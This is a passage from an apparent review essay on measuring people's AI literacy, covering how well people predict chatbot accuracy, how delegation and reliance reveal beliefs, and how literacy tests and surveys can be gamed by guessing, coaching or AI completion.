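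In the studies described so far, people had to predict whether the model would succeed before seeing its answer. But the official usually has the summary in front of her when she decides whether to trust it. Mark Steyvers and colleagues studied this situation in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*.

A language model gives each possible answer a probability, which researchers can read but users normally don't see. Steyvers and colleagues call this probability the model's confidence. They showed people questions with the model's answer and explanation, and asked them to estimate the probability that each answer was right. The 301 participants each judged 40 answers, either from GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2 to multiple-choice exam questions or from a version of GPT-4o to trivia questions.

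Steyvers and colleagues measured calibration with the expected calibration error, which groups the judgements by stated probability and averages the size of the gaps between probability and accuracy, whether they are overestimates or underestimates. (For the colleague with the ten tasks, this error is 22 points. His overall overestimate is only 8 points because saying 90% when the model always succeeded partly cancels out saying 50% when it always failed.) The models' own confidence had a much lower error than people's confidence in the models. The researchers call this difference the calibration gap. On the exam questions, it arose mainly because people overestimated how often the models were right.

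People also discriminated worse than the models did:

| Model and questions | AUC of the model's confidence | AUC of people's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, exam questions | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, exam questions | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' figures are ordinary. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* puts the typical range for factual questions at 0.70 to 0.85. The models' figures also show that the errors were partly predictable, so randomness in the models can't fully explain people's poor discrimination.

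The team had the models write explanations in three lengths. For GPT-3.5, the median was 115 words for the long version, 34 for the short one and 9 for a bare statement such as "I am not sure the answer is [B]". People were more confident in an answer when its explanation was longer, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones (an AUC of 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements). An official who trusts a summary more because it comes with three paragraphs of reasoning would be making the same mistake of treating length as a sign of accuracy.

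People responded sensibly when the wording expressed doubt. But the improvement from matching the wording to the model's confidence came from a simulation, in which the team took ratings they had already collected and kept those where the wording happened to fit the model's confidence. In the selected data from the exam questions, people's own final answers were no more accurate than before.

The overestimation in this study partly reflects how the team picked the questions. To get equal numbers of questions at different levels of model confidence, they included many that the models were unsure about. GPT-3.5 got 55% of the selected questions right and PaLM 2 got 50%. A participant who knew GPT-3.5's accuracy on the full set of over 14,000 questions would still have overestimated its accuracy on this selection. This problem affects the AUC figures less.

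*Human-AI Interaction* (2026) found a much higher rate of misjudgement. Students looked at answers from GPT, Claude and Gemini to problems about digital circuits, and on seven of the questions, 68% of the students' judgements called a wrong answer correct. But the students were asked which model had produced the correct answer, so they may have picked one even when all three looked doubtful.

### Stated accuracy against measured accuracy

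A simpler measure is to ask people how often an AI is right overall. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) did this at the end of an experiment with 377 people in the US. ("DGP" means data-generating process, here the unknown workings behind the AI's advice.) Participants looked at 160 photographs of faces and estimated the probability that each person was over 21. An "AI Assistant", which was an image classifier rather than a chatbot, then classified the person as more likely over or under 21, and participants could revise their estimate.

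The researchers told about half the participants beforehand that the AI was right about 76% of the time. Afterwards, everyone estimated how often it had been right.

| | Measured accuracy | Average belief, people told the accuracy | Average belief, people not told |
|---|---|---|---|
| All recommendations | 76.3% | 68.2% | 67.0% |
| "Over 21" recommendations | 73.3% | 70.9% | 65.1% |
| "Under 21" recommendations | 80.0% | 62.2% | 58.3% |

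Both groups underestimated the AI by 8 or 9 points on average. Individual estimates were off by more, an average of 14 points among those who knew the figure and 18 among those who didn't. In the last two rows, both groups had more faith in the "over 21" recommendations, which were less reliable.

The informed group may have misread a statistic, but this can't be the whole explanation for their mistake, because the uninformed group made the same mistake without seeing the numbers. The researchers had told the informed group that the AI recognised 83% of the people over 21 and 70% of the people under 21. Participants could easily mistake the 83% for how often an "over 21" label is right. Half the faces were over 21, so out of 100 faces the AI would label about 41 or 42 correctly as over 21 and 15 wrongly. An "over 21" label is therefore right about 73% of the time, and the same calculation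 gives about 80% for an "under 21" label.

Uninformed participants had little evidence of how accurate the AI was, since they went from one face straight to the next. Their own first guesses were right only about 62% of the time. If their errors were unrelated to the AI's, someone who checked the AI against guesses of that quality would have found that the two agreed about 56% of the time, and might have concluded that the AI was worse than it was. In general, people who are worse than an AI at a task can't easily tell how good it is.

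People overestimated the chatbots on exam questions and underestimated the image classifier. Fluent explanations may well account for the difference, but so could the kind of task or the way the questions were picked. Neither study is enough to conclude that people generally overestimate or underestimate AI.

### Choosing the tasks

Testing whether people can spot failures gets harder as models improve. If a model gets 97% of tasks right, a set of 40 contains about one failure, which is too few to estimate discrimination. A researcher would have to run about 670 tasks to find 20 failures.

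She could then show people 20 failures and 20 successes. This works for measuring discrimination, because AUC doesn't depend on the proportion of failures. But it invalidates the measurement of calibration unless she tells people the proportion, because a well-informed person would give every task a 97% chance of success and appear to overestimate the model by 47 points. It would be better to measure calibration separately, on a random sample of tasks.

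She should also run the model several times on each task. If it solves a task half the time, even someone who knows this and predicts 50% gets 0.25 for that task, whether a single run succeeds or fails. Kelly and colleagues ran each of their tasks six times. The best five models had an average chance of only 85.8% of being right on all 16 tries at a task (four tries at each of four versions), so the question also has to specify whether the model must succeed on one try or on all of them.

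Forty tasks, even well-chosen ones, are too few to reveal much about one person. If the model gets 22 right and 18 wrong, roughly the mix in the GPT-3.5 questions, someone whose true AUC is 0.60 could easily score anywhere from 0.42 to 0.78. A manager could not use such a test to decide whether this official predicts better than chance.

### What people mean by 90%

Some people say 90% when they mean "probably", and others say 50% when they have no idea. These habits affect the Brier score even though they have nothing to do with AI, so they add what Messick calls construct-irrelevant variance. They affect AUC much less, because it depends only on how a person ranks the tasks. A cautious person who predicts a 60% chance of success on every task the model gets right and 55% on every task it gets wrong has a perfect AUC.

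In the experiment with faces, people's estimates did not cluster at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, although the range from 96% to 100% was the most common, with 14% of first estimates. People answered by moving a slider with no preset position, which may have helped prevent clustering. Researchers could also ask for a count, such as "How many of these ten letters will it summarise without an error?"

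Researchers can also check whether a person's probabilities are merely on the wrong scale. They would use half of the tasks to measure how often the model succeeds when the person says 90% or 50%, and then adjust the forecasts for the other half to match. If the adjusted forecasts score well, as the colleague's would, the person knows a good deal about the model but is bad at expressing it in numbers.

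### Paying for accurate forecasts

Participants who get a flat fee lose no money by answering at random. Vafa and colleagues paid everyone $2.50, and Steyvers and colleagues paid $8 or $5. One remedy is to pay people for accuracy, but a poorly chosen payment rule can lead them to misreport their confidence. For example, if a participant gets a dollar whenever her forecast is on the correct side of 50%, she earns just as much by saying 100% as by saying the 70% she believes.

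The Brier score avoids this flaw because her expected penalty is always lowest when she states the probability she believes. If she believes 70% and says 70%, her expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Saying 100% raises it to 0.30, and saying 50% raises it to 0.25.

Paying people in proportion to their score still distorts answers somewhat, because those who dislike risk will move theirs towards 50% to avoid a large loss. Economists therefore often use the binarized scoring rule, under which the score determines the chance of winning a fixed prize. With the $6 prize that Kovach and colleagues offered, the official would have a 79% chance of winning if she said 70%, and a 70% chance if she said 100%. Anyone who wants the prize should therefore answer honestly, however much they dislike risk.

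Kovach and colleagues cite earlier evidence that people report less truthfully when they are given detailed information about the bonus rule. So they told participants only that honest answers gave them the best chance of the bonus, and offered the details afterwards. They did not pay for the final question about the AI's overall accuracy, so some of the errors in the table may be due to carelessness.

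People expected ChatGPT to struggle with the school mathematics questions that people find hard, even though they had money at stake. This makes carelessness a less convincing explanation for their errors. The registered plan for the research, *Human learning about AI performance* (Raux, 2023), specified paying participants for accurate predictions using the binarized scoring rule.

### From quiz questions to the official's desk

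Most of these studies used short questions with one right answer, because researchers can mark them automatically. The official's tasks are longer, and some outputs, such as summaries, can be mostly right. She also knows her subject, whereas the people who judged exam answers mostly did not. After seeing GPT-3.5's answers, they got 51% of the questions right, about the same as the model. An expert might be much better at telling right answers from wrong ones, so their AUC of 0.59 is a poor estimate of hers.

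People who learn to predict a model in a study may not learn to do so at work, where they often get less feedback. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), participants stated their belief about an AI's accuracy before and after each trial, and saw the right answer in between. Showing the answer was meant to ensure that changes in trust reflected the AI's performance and not doubt about the task. An official who reads an AI's summary at work may never find out that it was wrong.

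Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents real mistakes by a parenting chatbot. All the mistaken answers were equally useless, but some were mistakes a person might make, such as advice on where to install a car seat when the user had asked which brand to buy. Others were on a different subject altogether. These strange mistakes lowered parents' estimates of the chatbot's performance by 80% more than the understandable ones, even though most of its answers were very useful. People therefore judge AI by human standards in more realistic settings as well as on mathematics quizzes.

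This doesn't show whether people who forecast well on a quiz also forecast well at work, which employers would need to know. A department could find out with a small study. Thirty officials would take a forecasting quiz about the office chatbot. Over the following month, they would estimate how likely each of 40 real summaries was to be free of errors, and a colleague would then check it. If the two sets of scores were closely related, the department could use the quiz instead of the month of checking. Otherwise, it would have to test officials' forecasts on their own work.

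## Does the way people use AI show what they understand?

How people use AI is weak evidence of what they believe about it. The licensing official may have the chatbot write a summary because she expects it to do well, or because she is in a hurry and a mistake would have few consequences for her. Her manager sees the same behaviour either way. It is also unclear how well a test of AI literacy predicts what she will do at work.

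### Do scores predict good use?

Some of the best evidence for a knowledge test comes from the study of 83 people mentioned earlier, described in *GLAT* (2024). The participants, all students with medical or nursing backgrounds, looked at three charts of how nurses had worked in a training simulation, wrote 100 words about them, and answered six questions. They then did the same with new data and a chatbot built on GPT-4o. The researchers tried to predict how well the students did with the chatbot from their GLAT scores, self-rated ChatGPT literacy, skill at reading charts, and results without the chatbot.

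With the other three factors held equal, students who scored one standard deviation higher on GLAT did 0.22 standard deviations better with the chatbot. The figure for self-ratings was −0.16, which could easily be chance. Skill at reading charts mattered more than either (0.32).

The figure for GLAT is imprecise, with a 95% interval from about 0.01 to 0.43. Oddly, students' results without the chatbot hardly predicted their results with it (0.10). Perhaps the task was too short to measure ability well, or perhaps the chatbot could do much of it alone. If the task measured ability badly, the researchers could not fully adjust for ability, and GLAT may have predicted success partly because able students do better at most things.

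A general test may also not match the job closely enough. In *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited*, Bogart, Warrier and colleagues (2025) describe a US Navy robotics course that included six modules on using AI. They gave one group of 13 trainees Hornberger's test almost unchanged. For the next 13 trainees, they dropped 17 questions as outdated, obscure or off topic, and wrote 13 new ones. One of the outdated questions assumed that humans are better than AI at proving mathematical theorems. Scores did not rise significantly on either version after the course, although trainees clearly improved on quizzes about the modules.

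The second group then competed against five military surveillance specialists on practical tasks. They also answered multiple-choice questions about realistic situations. In one, an AI model predicts landing gear failures, but engineers wrote only "mechanical issue" in many of the reports used to check it. The competitor has to recognise that inconsistent labels may keep the model from learning useful patterns.

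| Practical task | Correlation with revised general test | Correlation with scenario questions |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining one's choices in writing | 0.24 | 0.70 |
| Training a model to recognise objects | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Collecting and labelling photographs | 0.51 | 0.39 |

Bogart and colleagues conclude that scenario questions are the better measure of applied AI literacy. That is plausible, but the correlations come from ten people. The 95% interval runs from about 0.13 to 0.92 for the 0.70 correlation and from about −0.46 to 0.76 for the 0.24 correlation, so the difference could be due to chance. The scenario questions were also part of the same competition as the practical tasks, so anyone who was tired or unmotivated that day would have done worse on both. The practical tasks mostly involved preparing data for an AI model, so they are weak evidence of how well somebody works with a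 chatbot.

Self-reported habits predict to some extent how accurately people judge statements. Lau, Low and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use*, asked 191 adults to complete the 13-question scale mentioned earlier and then judge 12 statements in a chatbot window, six true and six false. Each statement had a useful, irrelevant or broken source link, or no link. People who scored one point higher on the scale judged 6.9 percentage points more of the statements correctly. The correlation was about 0.25, so the scale accounted for about 6% of the variation in accuracy.

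Part of the association between scale scores and accuracy may come from how accuracy was scored. Participants could answer "unsure", which counted as wrong, so somebody who was unsure about everything would get 0% and somebody who guessed every time would get about 50%. The scale predicted accuracy best when there was no useful link (10.3 points per scale point, against a non-significant 3.5 with a useful link). Lau and colleagues think high scorers looked for evidence elsewhere, but a greater willingness to guess would produce the same pattern. Measuring accuracy among only the definite answers would help distinguish these explanations.

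Self-ratings predicted performance less well in the French school study, *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*. The 116 pupils used a chatbot to solve six science problems, each with a prompt suggested by the researchers. Half of the prompts left out information the chatbot needed. Pupils' answers to a questionnaire about AI correlated at 0.01 with the quality of their solutions, though with 116 pupils the true correlation could be almost 0.2 in either direction. The questionnaire also covered trust, attitudes and usefulness, so it did not measure only self-rated knowledge.

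The workshop in that study shows why good behaviour need not mean better understanding. The 76 pupils who had attended it two days earlier accepted 51.5% of the incomplete prompts, compared with 66.7% for the other 40. When they did accept one, they asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9%. Yet they were not reliably better at telling complete prompts from incomplete ones. The researchers suggest that the workshop may have helped pupils act on problems they noticed, more than it helped them notice problems. (The school's timetable determined which classes attended, so the groups may have differed from the start.)

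### Same belief, different behaviour

To infer a belief from a choice, we need a model of the choice. Let p be the success rate that a person believes an AI has, G what they gain when its output is right, L what they lose when it is wrong, and c the cost of checking. Somebody who wants the best result on average will delegate the task if

p × G > (1 − p) × L + c

Suppose the official saves 20 minutes whenever the chatbot gets a summary right and spends 2 minutes checking each summary. She loses an average of 60 minutes when a summary is wrong, even with the checking. The table compares her with two colleagues. One does the same job, and the other works in the appeals office, where mistakes waste more time.

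| | Believed success rate | Cost of a wrong summary | Expected gain | Expected cost | Delegates? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official | 95% | 60 minutes | 19 minutes | 5 minutes | Yes |
| Colleague, same office | 80% | 60 minutes | 16 minutes | 14 minutes | Yes |
| Colleague, appeals office | 80% | 100 minutes | 16 minutes | 22 minutes | No |

If the chatbot's true success rate is 80%, the official overestimates it by 15 points, but she behaves exactly like the colleague in her office who estimates it correctly. The colleague in the appeals office also estimates the rate correctly but never uses the chatbot, so a manager would be wrong to conclude from this that he underestimates AI.

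The official's choice to delegate shows only that she puts the success rate above (L + c) / (G + L), which here is 62/80, or 77.5%. A researcher can narrow this down by increasing the loss from a mistake. If she still delegates when she would lose 300 minutes to a wrong summary, but stops at 400, her belief must lie between about 94% and 96%. This works in an experiment, where the researcher can set the gains and losses in money, though it still assumes that she doesn't mind risk. In her everyday work, a researcher doesn't know exactly how much she would lose from a mistake, and she may not know either.

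Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, work out a fuller model in which people also choose how hard to check and differ in how well they catch errors. In their main example, the worker succeeds at 75% of tasks alone and the AI at 65%. The worker gains 8 units from a success and loses 6 from a failure. It follows that a worker who cannot catch the AI's errors should delegate whenever doing the task by hand costs more than

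(8 + 6) × (0.75 − believed success rate of the AI)

A worker who knows the true rate of 65% delegates the task if doing it by hand needs more than 1.4 units. Huang and colleagues then let the believed rate differ from the true one, so that workers choose based on the believed rate but get results based on the true one. A worker who believes the rate is 70% delegates if the task needs more than 0.7 units, and one who believes it is 60% delegates if it needs more than 2.1. With any of these three beliefs, a worker who needs 3 units delegates the task, and one who needs 0.5 does it by hand. The choice depends on which of these beliefs a worker holds only if the worker needs between 0.7 and 2.1 units.

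Whether people check the AI's work is no better a guide to what they believe about it. Take two workers who both know that the AI succeeds 65% of the time, and for whom doing the task takes 2 units of effort. One is good at catching errors (a reliability of 1 in the model) and the other is poor at it (0.1). In the model, the good checker delegates and checks enough to catch about 59% of the errors, which raises the success rate to about 80%. The poor checker delegates without checking, because checking would take more effort than it is worth to him. His success rate falls from 75%, when he does the task himself, to 65%. He knows exactly how often the AI fails and accepts the failures to save effort, even though he looks like someone who trusts AI too much.

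These numbers are illustrations, and Huang and colleagues did not test the model on real workers' choices. The researchers do show how to fit it to data, using one clinician's readings of 38 chest X-ray cases. Working alone, the clinician got 17 cases completely right and the AI got 14. With the AI's output, the clinician got 15 right, and the average time per case fell from 173 to 117 seconds. These results could have come from a clinician who overestimated the AI or from one who knew how accurate it was and wanted to finish sooner. The two-case difference could also be chance.

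### Using a chatbot to add 27 and 56

People also delegate tasks that they could do faster themselves. The gap reported earlier, between a predicted 33% and an actual 47% of tasks done with AI, comes from *The efficiency-gain illusion*. Its 24 tasks all took less than five minutes, and some were as simple as adding 27 and 56. When asked for another word for "enjoy", 54% of participants used the chatbot, although almost nobody in a separate group had chosen AI for this task.

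That separate group weakens the comparison. The researchers asked its members how they would "prefer" to do each task and compared their answers with what other people did, so the results can't show that any individual was wrong about their own behaviour. Stating a preference is also not quite the same as predicting what you will do. The chatbot was right below the answer box, and some participants used it out of curiosity or to double-check an answer they already had.

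The results on time are stronger. The researchers randomly assigned 1,001 people to do the tasks with or without AI, and asked 600 people to predict how long the tasks would take.

| Average per task | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Time without AI | 99 seconds | 94 seconds |
| Time with AI | 43 seconds | 86 seconds |
| Time saved by AI | 56 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

On the easy versions of the tasks, people with AI took 10 seconds longer than people without it, largely because they had to write a prompt and read the reply. But they found the work less demanding, rating the effort 1.74 on average on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.36 for people without AI. So anyone who cared more about effort than time had a reason to use the chatbot, though people expected it to save more effort than it did.

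None of this shows that people overestimated what the chatbot could do, since anyone who expected it to add 27 and 56 correctly was right. In the simple model, they were wrong about G, the gain from delegating. A researcher who looked only at how much they used AI might have concluded instead that they were wrong about p, the believed success rate.

Recent use of AI also affects whether people choose it. In a further experiment, the researchers randomly assigned people to do two tasks either with AI or alone, and then let everyone choose. Those who had just used AI chose it for 44.5% of the next tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had worked alone. Because assignment was random, the groups probably did not differ much beforehand in what they thought AI could do. The people who had used AI were also less likely to agree afterwards that working alone was faster, so using it had not corrected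 their mistake about time.

### Following good advice and rejecting bad advice

Many researchers therefore ask the narrower question of whether people rely on AI appropriately. They give participants advice from an AI that is sometimes wrong, and measure how often participants follow correct advice and reject wrong advice. The table shows two imaginary people answering yes-or-no questions, where rejecting wrong advice always leads to the right answer.

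| | Follows correct advice | Rejects wrong advice | Right answers if the AI is 90% accurate | Right answers if the AI is 50% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting person | 90% | 40% | 85% | 65% |
| Sceptical person | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

The trusting person does much better than the sceptical person with the good AI and worse with the poor AI, although neither person's habits have changed. Overall accuracy therefore reflects both the ability to tell good advice from bad and a general readiness to defer. Comparing how often each person follows correct and wrong advice helps separate the two. The trusting person follows 90% of the correct advice and 60% of the wrong advice, a difference of 30 points. For the sceptical person the difference is 40 points (70% against 30%), so the sceptic is better at telling good advice from bad.

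Real people differ a good deal in how readily they defer. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, reanalysed an experiment in which 1,621 people classified the sentiment of texts or solved logic problems, either alone or with an AI's recommendation and explanation. For people with AI, they estimated general judgement separately from deference, meaning how much a person's accuracy depended on whether the advice was correct. In some of the tasks, people varied almost as much in deference as in judgement. On every question the AI got wrong, people with its advice did worse than people working alone. Riedl and Weidmann point out that a person's accuracy in such a study should change with the AI's error rate, as it does for the two people in the table.

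Even the two separate rates don't isolate what somebody understands about AI. If an official already had the same answer in mind as the AI, accepting its advice doesn't show whether she relies on it. Researchers can exclude such cases by recording her answer before she sees the advice and counting only the disagreements. But people who know a subject well are still harder to mislead. An official who knows that a rule was repealed last year will reject a summary that relies on it, even if she knows nothing about chatbots. One way to account for this is to compare people who do equally well without AI.

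Verí argues that reliance is appropriate only if people's trust responds to evidence about the system and their actions match the risk of the task. By that standard, accepting an unchecked summary can be sensible when a mistake would waste two minutes, but reckless when it would lose someone their licence. Researchers who only count how often people accept wrong advice record both as the same error.

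Questionnaires don't avoid any of these problems. Verí describes one by Hou and colleagues that people complete after solving a problem with AI. It sorts their reliance into reflective, cautious, thoughtless and collaborative types. The questionnaire was consistent across large samples, but people who accept wrong answers without noticing may sincerely report being careful.

### Ability with AI as a separate trait

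If some people are better at working with AI than others, it might be possible to measure that ability directly. Riedl and Weidmann tried this with data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with either GPT-4o or a much weaker model, Llama-3.1-8B.

| | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the model alone | 71% | 39% |
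| Average gain for people using it | 24 points | 16 points |
| Tasks where people switched from wrong to right | 29% | 25% |
| Tasks where people switched from right to wrong | 8.6% | 12.3% |

People working alone got 55.5% of the questions right. Those who had Llama improved a lot even though Llama alone did worse than they did alone, so they can't just have been copying its answers. The last three rows are estimates from a statistical model that adjusts for question difficulty.

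The model extends item response theory by giving each person two abilities, one for working alone and one for working with AI. It predicted held-out answers clearly better than a model with a single ability. Among the people who answered the most questions alone, the correlation between the two abilities was 0.64. About 59% of the variation in ability with AI (1 − 0.64²) is therefore unrelated to the ability to work alone, and the figure is still 38% at the top of the correlation's uncertainty range. An employer who picked the people who solve problems best alone would often miss people who do very well with AI. These results describe people in general and can't be used to rank individuals, because participants answered only about three questions alone on average.

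Riedl and Weidmann scored people's prompts to an AI for signs that the user was thinking about what information the AI had or needed. People who did this more had higher ability when working with the AI, but not when working alone. The same user also got better replies at moments when they did this more.

This fits the idea that accurate beliefs about an AI help people use it well, but the evidence is indirect. Someone who is trying harder may explain a problem more fully in a prompt without knowing any more about what the AI can do. Researchers could instead ask participants, before they start working with the AI, to forecast which questions it will get right. If good forecasters then gained more from the AI than equally able people who forecast badly, that would be much stronger evidence that understanding matters.

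### Low literacy and willingness to use AI

Tully, Longoni and Appel found that people who knew less about AI tended to want to use it more. They traced this to a sense that AI is magical rather than to beliefs about its capability. Their explanation suggests that some people are keen on AI for reasons that have little to do with how often they expect it to succeed, which the simple model of delegation does not account for.

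Other studies have mixed results, partly because they measure different things. In the Israeli study by Klein-Avraham and colleagues, people who knew more about how to assess AI-generated information trusted generative AI less, according to Verí. This fits what Tully and her colleagues found. Lau and colleagues, however, found that people who scored higher on their scale used AI more often, with a correlation of 0.26 among 290 Americans. But that scale partly measures how motivated people are to learn about AI, which is probably correlated with using it, and the sample excluded anyone who never used AI.

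General attitudes toward AI may influence how much people use it more than knowledge or thinking habits do. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, people who were more optimistic about AI used a chatbot for more of the study's tasks, while people who enjoy thinking used it about as much as everyone else.

None of these studies replicates the work of Tully and her colleagues, since trust and frequency of use are not the same as openness to AI. A good replication would give people a knowledge test that covers what AI can do, ask how often they expect a particular AI to succeed, and then let them choose whether to use that AI on tasks where mistakes cost them money. With all three measurements from the same people, researchers could tell whether those who know less expect too much of AI, care less about its mistakes, or just enjoy using it.

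## How can the scores be gamed?

The 514 people who took the AICOS knowledge test for its developers earned £7.20 an hour regardless of their scores. If a promotion depended on her score, the licensing official would have a reason to aim for a high one, and she could get it without understanding AI any better. She could overrate herself on a questionnaire, or agree with every statement. On a test, she could guess, memorise the terms that come up, or have a chatbot answer for her.

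### Claiming to know terms that don't exist

The official can raise her score on a self-report scale just by picking higher numbers. If she gives herself 5 out of 5 for evaluating AI output, her manager can't tell whether she is competent, mistaken or lying. The weak correlations between self-ratings and test scores come mostly from people with no reason to lie, so self-ratings in job applications may well be even less accurate.

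Testers can catch some of this by asking people which AI terms they know and including a few invented ones, such as "reverse token grafting". Anyone who claims to know that term is overclaiming. The scoring can follow the method that Peh and colleagues use for people who check an AI's draft, which counts false alarms as well as hits. If H is the share of real terms a person claims to know and FA is the share of invented ones, then

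sensitivity = z(H) − z(FA)

criterion = −½ × (z(H) + z(FA))

Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve (0 for 50%, 1.28 for 90%). Sensitivity measures how well the person tells real terms from invented ones. A negative criterion means they readily claim to know terms.

| | Real terms claimed (of 20) | Invented terms claimed (of 10) | Sensitivity | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
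| Official | 16 | 1 | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| Colleague | 18 | 6 | 1.03 | −0.77 |

On an ordinary checklist, the colleague would score higher, with 18 terms to the official's 16. But he also claims to know six terms that don't exist, and his sensitivity is half the official's.

With only ten invented terms, the result is imprecise, because one more false claim would lower the official's sensitivity from 2.12 to 1.68. Some false claims are also honest mistakes. "Retrieval-augmented generation", in which a model looks up documents before it answers, is a real term from the GLAT test, but it sounds about as invented as "token grafting". Researchers also coin terms so fast that a tester would have to check before each use that the invented terms still have no meaning.

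COSMIN, the checklist that Lintner used to grade AI literacy scales, has no separate entry for overclaiming. A scale can therefore get good grades even if no one has checked whether people exaggerate when they answer it.

### Guessing, and agreeing with everything

Someone who knows 4 answers on a 12-question test with four options per question, and guesses the rest, will get 6 right on average. About one time in nine they will get at least 8.

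Markus and colleagues checked for guessing when they built AICOS. Of the 107 questions they tried out, 29 exceeded their limit for how often people without the knowledge answer correctly. In the final 51 questions, this guessing rate averages 13% and reaches 35% for one of them. For *GLAT*, adding a guessing term to the statistical model did not significantly improve the fit.

People who don't know the answer to a four-option question often get it right less than 25% of the time, because they rarely pick at random. Test developers base wrong options on common misconceptions, which draw people to them. Only 27% of test-takers correctly answered GLAT's question on what a large language model does, which is to generate text by predicting the next word. One of the wrong options was that it analyses and summarises large volumes of web content.

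Other questions are easy to answer without any knowledge of AI. GLAT includes the question "Should we impose restrictions on the outputs of generative AI technologies?", and one option is yes, to prevent the spread of harmful or misleading content. About 80% of test-takers answered correctly, but anyone who picks the most responsible-sounding option would also get it right.

The statistics don't reliably separate easy questions from guessable ones. One AICOS question had an estimated guessing rate of 75% in the trial of 107 questions and 0% in the analysis of the final 51. According to the second analysis, an average person gets it right about 94% of the time. With so few wrong answers, researchers can't tell from the data whether people knew the answer or found it obvious. Testing the questions on people who have never studied AI, and asking them to explain their choices, would help more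 than a larger sample.

Some people also tend to agree with any statement they are shown. If 14 of the 20 statements in a true-or-false test are true, someone who marks every statement true scores 70%. If only 10 are true, they score 50%, which is the average score from random guessing.

A self-report scale can mix statements like "I can tell when a chatbot is wrong" with ones like "I often can't tell whether a chatbot's answer is right". Someone who strongly agrees with both then scores in the middle of the scale. That is better than a top score, but it still doesn't show what they think of their own skill. Balancing the statements also doesn't stop people who want to look good, because they will read each statement and pick the more flattering answer.

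### Learning the vocabulary

Memorising what a token, a prompt and a hallucination are takes little effort. Verí argues that vocabulary recognition is "easy to coach and easy to game". That is not a research finding, but the published tests do make coaching possible. The GLAT paper prints all 25 draft questions with the answers highlighted, including the 20 used in the final test. Anyone can also practise on the *Self-Test for AI Literacy*, an online quiz that the Education University of Hong Kong (EdUHK) adapted from GLAT. The AICOS questions are public too, and the developers adapted 12 of the 51 from quizzes in free online courses. Seven of those 12 come from a single training platform, so people who took its courses may have already seen versions of these questions.

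The developers had a good reason to publish the questions and answer key, because other researchers can't find errors in them otherwise. But employers can't rely on a published test to decide whom to hire, because applicants could memorize the answers.

Coaching is also hard to separate from teaching. Someone who learns that chatbots can invent references has learned something true and useful. The score misleads only if it rises more than the person's understanding does. A researcher could check this by giving the published questions and new ones on the same topics to people who had prepared for the test and people who had not. If the prepared group did much better on the published questions than on the new ones, and the other group did equally well on both, the people who prepared had mostly learned the answers to the published questions.

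Testing companies usually respond by keeping a large bank of secret questions and limiting how often each one appears. This is expensive, and it prevents outsiders from finding errors in the answer key. But testers who ask about what AI can do have to keep writing new questions anyway.

Test writers can also ask for more than recall. In the US Navy course, the general test questions mostly required trainees to remember and understand the material. Bogart and colleagues wrote scenario questions that required trainees to work out what had caused a problem or how to fix it. Verí suggests changing one premise partway through a task and asking the person what they would do next. People can prepare for scenarios too, but they can't answer a new one by reciting a definition.

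### When a chatbot takes the test

Nobody appears to have published a language model's score on AICOS, GLAT or any other AI literacy test. The experiment would cost little, and the scores would probably be very high, since the questions cover widely taught facts and some are online with their answers. A model might lose marks for correct answers where the answer key is out of date, as with GLAT's question about summarising the latest market trends.

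Closer evidence comes from hiring. In Virginia Tech's *The days of unproctored testing may be over* (2025), researchers gave a model newer than GPT-4 the commercial tests that employers use for entry-level professional jobs. The model did much better than GPT-4, and the researchers expected few if any unsupervised tests to remain safe. Models have become much more capable since then.

Participants took AICOS online, unsupervised. Markus and colleagues asked them to promise not to use any aids and, with their consent, recorded when they switched to another browser tab. These measures are reasonable for a study in which nobody gains from cheating, but they would be weak protection for a promotion exam.

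Software can also fill in a whole survey without a person. *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a survey about how people understand AI, which 3,242 Americans had taken in late 2025. Respondents gave up to five associations with "AI", rated their trust in AI, use of it, expertise in it and willingness to take risks with it, and explained their expertise rating in writing. Nine AI agents then completed the same survey 40 times each.

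Every agent failed at least one of the checks for automated answers, but no single check reliably caught all of them. The agents were easiest to detect from their written answers. Their self-ratings were much closer to people's, which is a problem for AI literacy scales because these consist almost entirely of self-ratings. Some of the agents ran on the researchers' own computer, where the only cost per survey was electricity.

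The study compared each agent's average answers with people's average answers, so it doesn't show how often a researcher would correctly identify a single respondent as a person or an agent. The survey also had no right or wrong answers. Rilla and colleagues cite estimates that agents are still rare on most of the platforms where researchers recruit participants. The results show what agents can do, but existing survey data on AI literacy may still come mostly from people.

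Statistical methods can detect AI-generated answers very well under favourable conditions. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) reports that classifiers separated real people from AI-generated respondents on a 68-question survey with an average AUC of 0.992 across 37 models, where 1 is perfect. But each classifier learned from examples of the model's answers, and an employer doesn't know which model a candidate used. A knowledge test also gives a classifier less to detect, since a correct answer looks the same whether a person or an AI gives it.

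In the same study, GPT-5.4 answered the survey repeatedly, and its answers correlated at 0.93 from one time to the next, compared with a published average of 0.78 for people. AI agents in a sample could therefore make a scale look more reliable while making its scores meaningless.

The obvious remedy is to supervise the test. A cheaper version is to let everyone take it at home and supervise only a short follow-up test, with different questions, for those who pass. If the official scores 11 out of 12 at home and 5 in the office, her manager has reason to ask why. The drop would not prove that she cheated, because regression to the mean could explain part of it.

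### The AI floor

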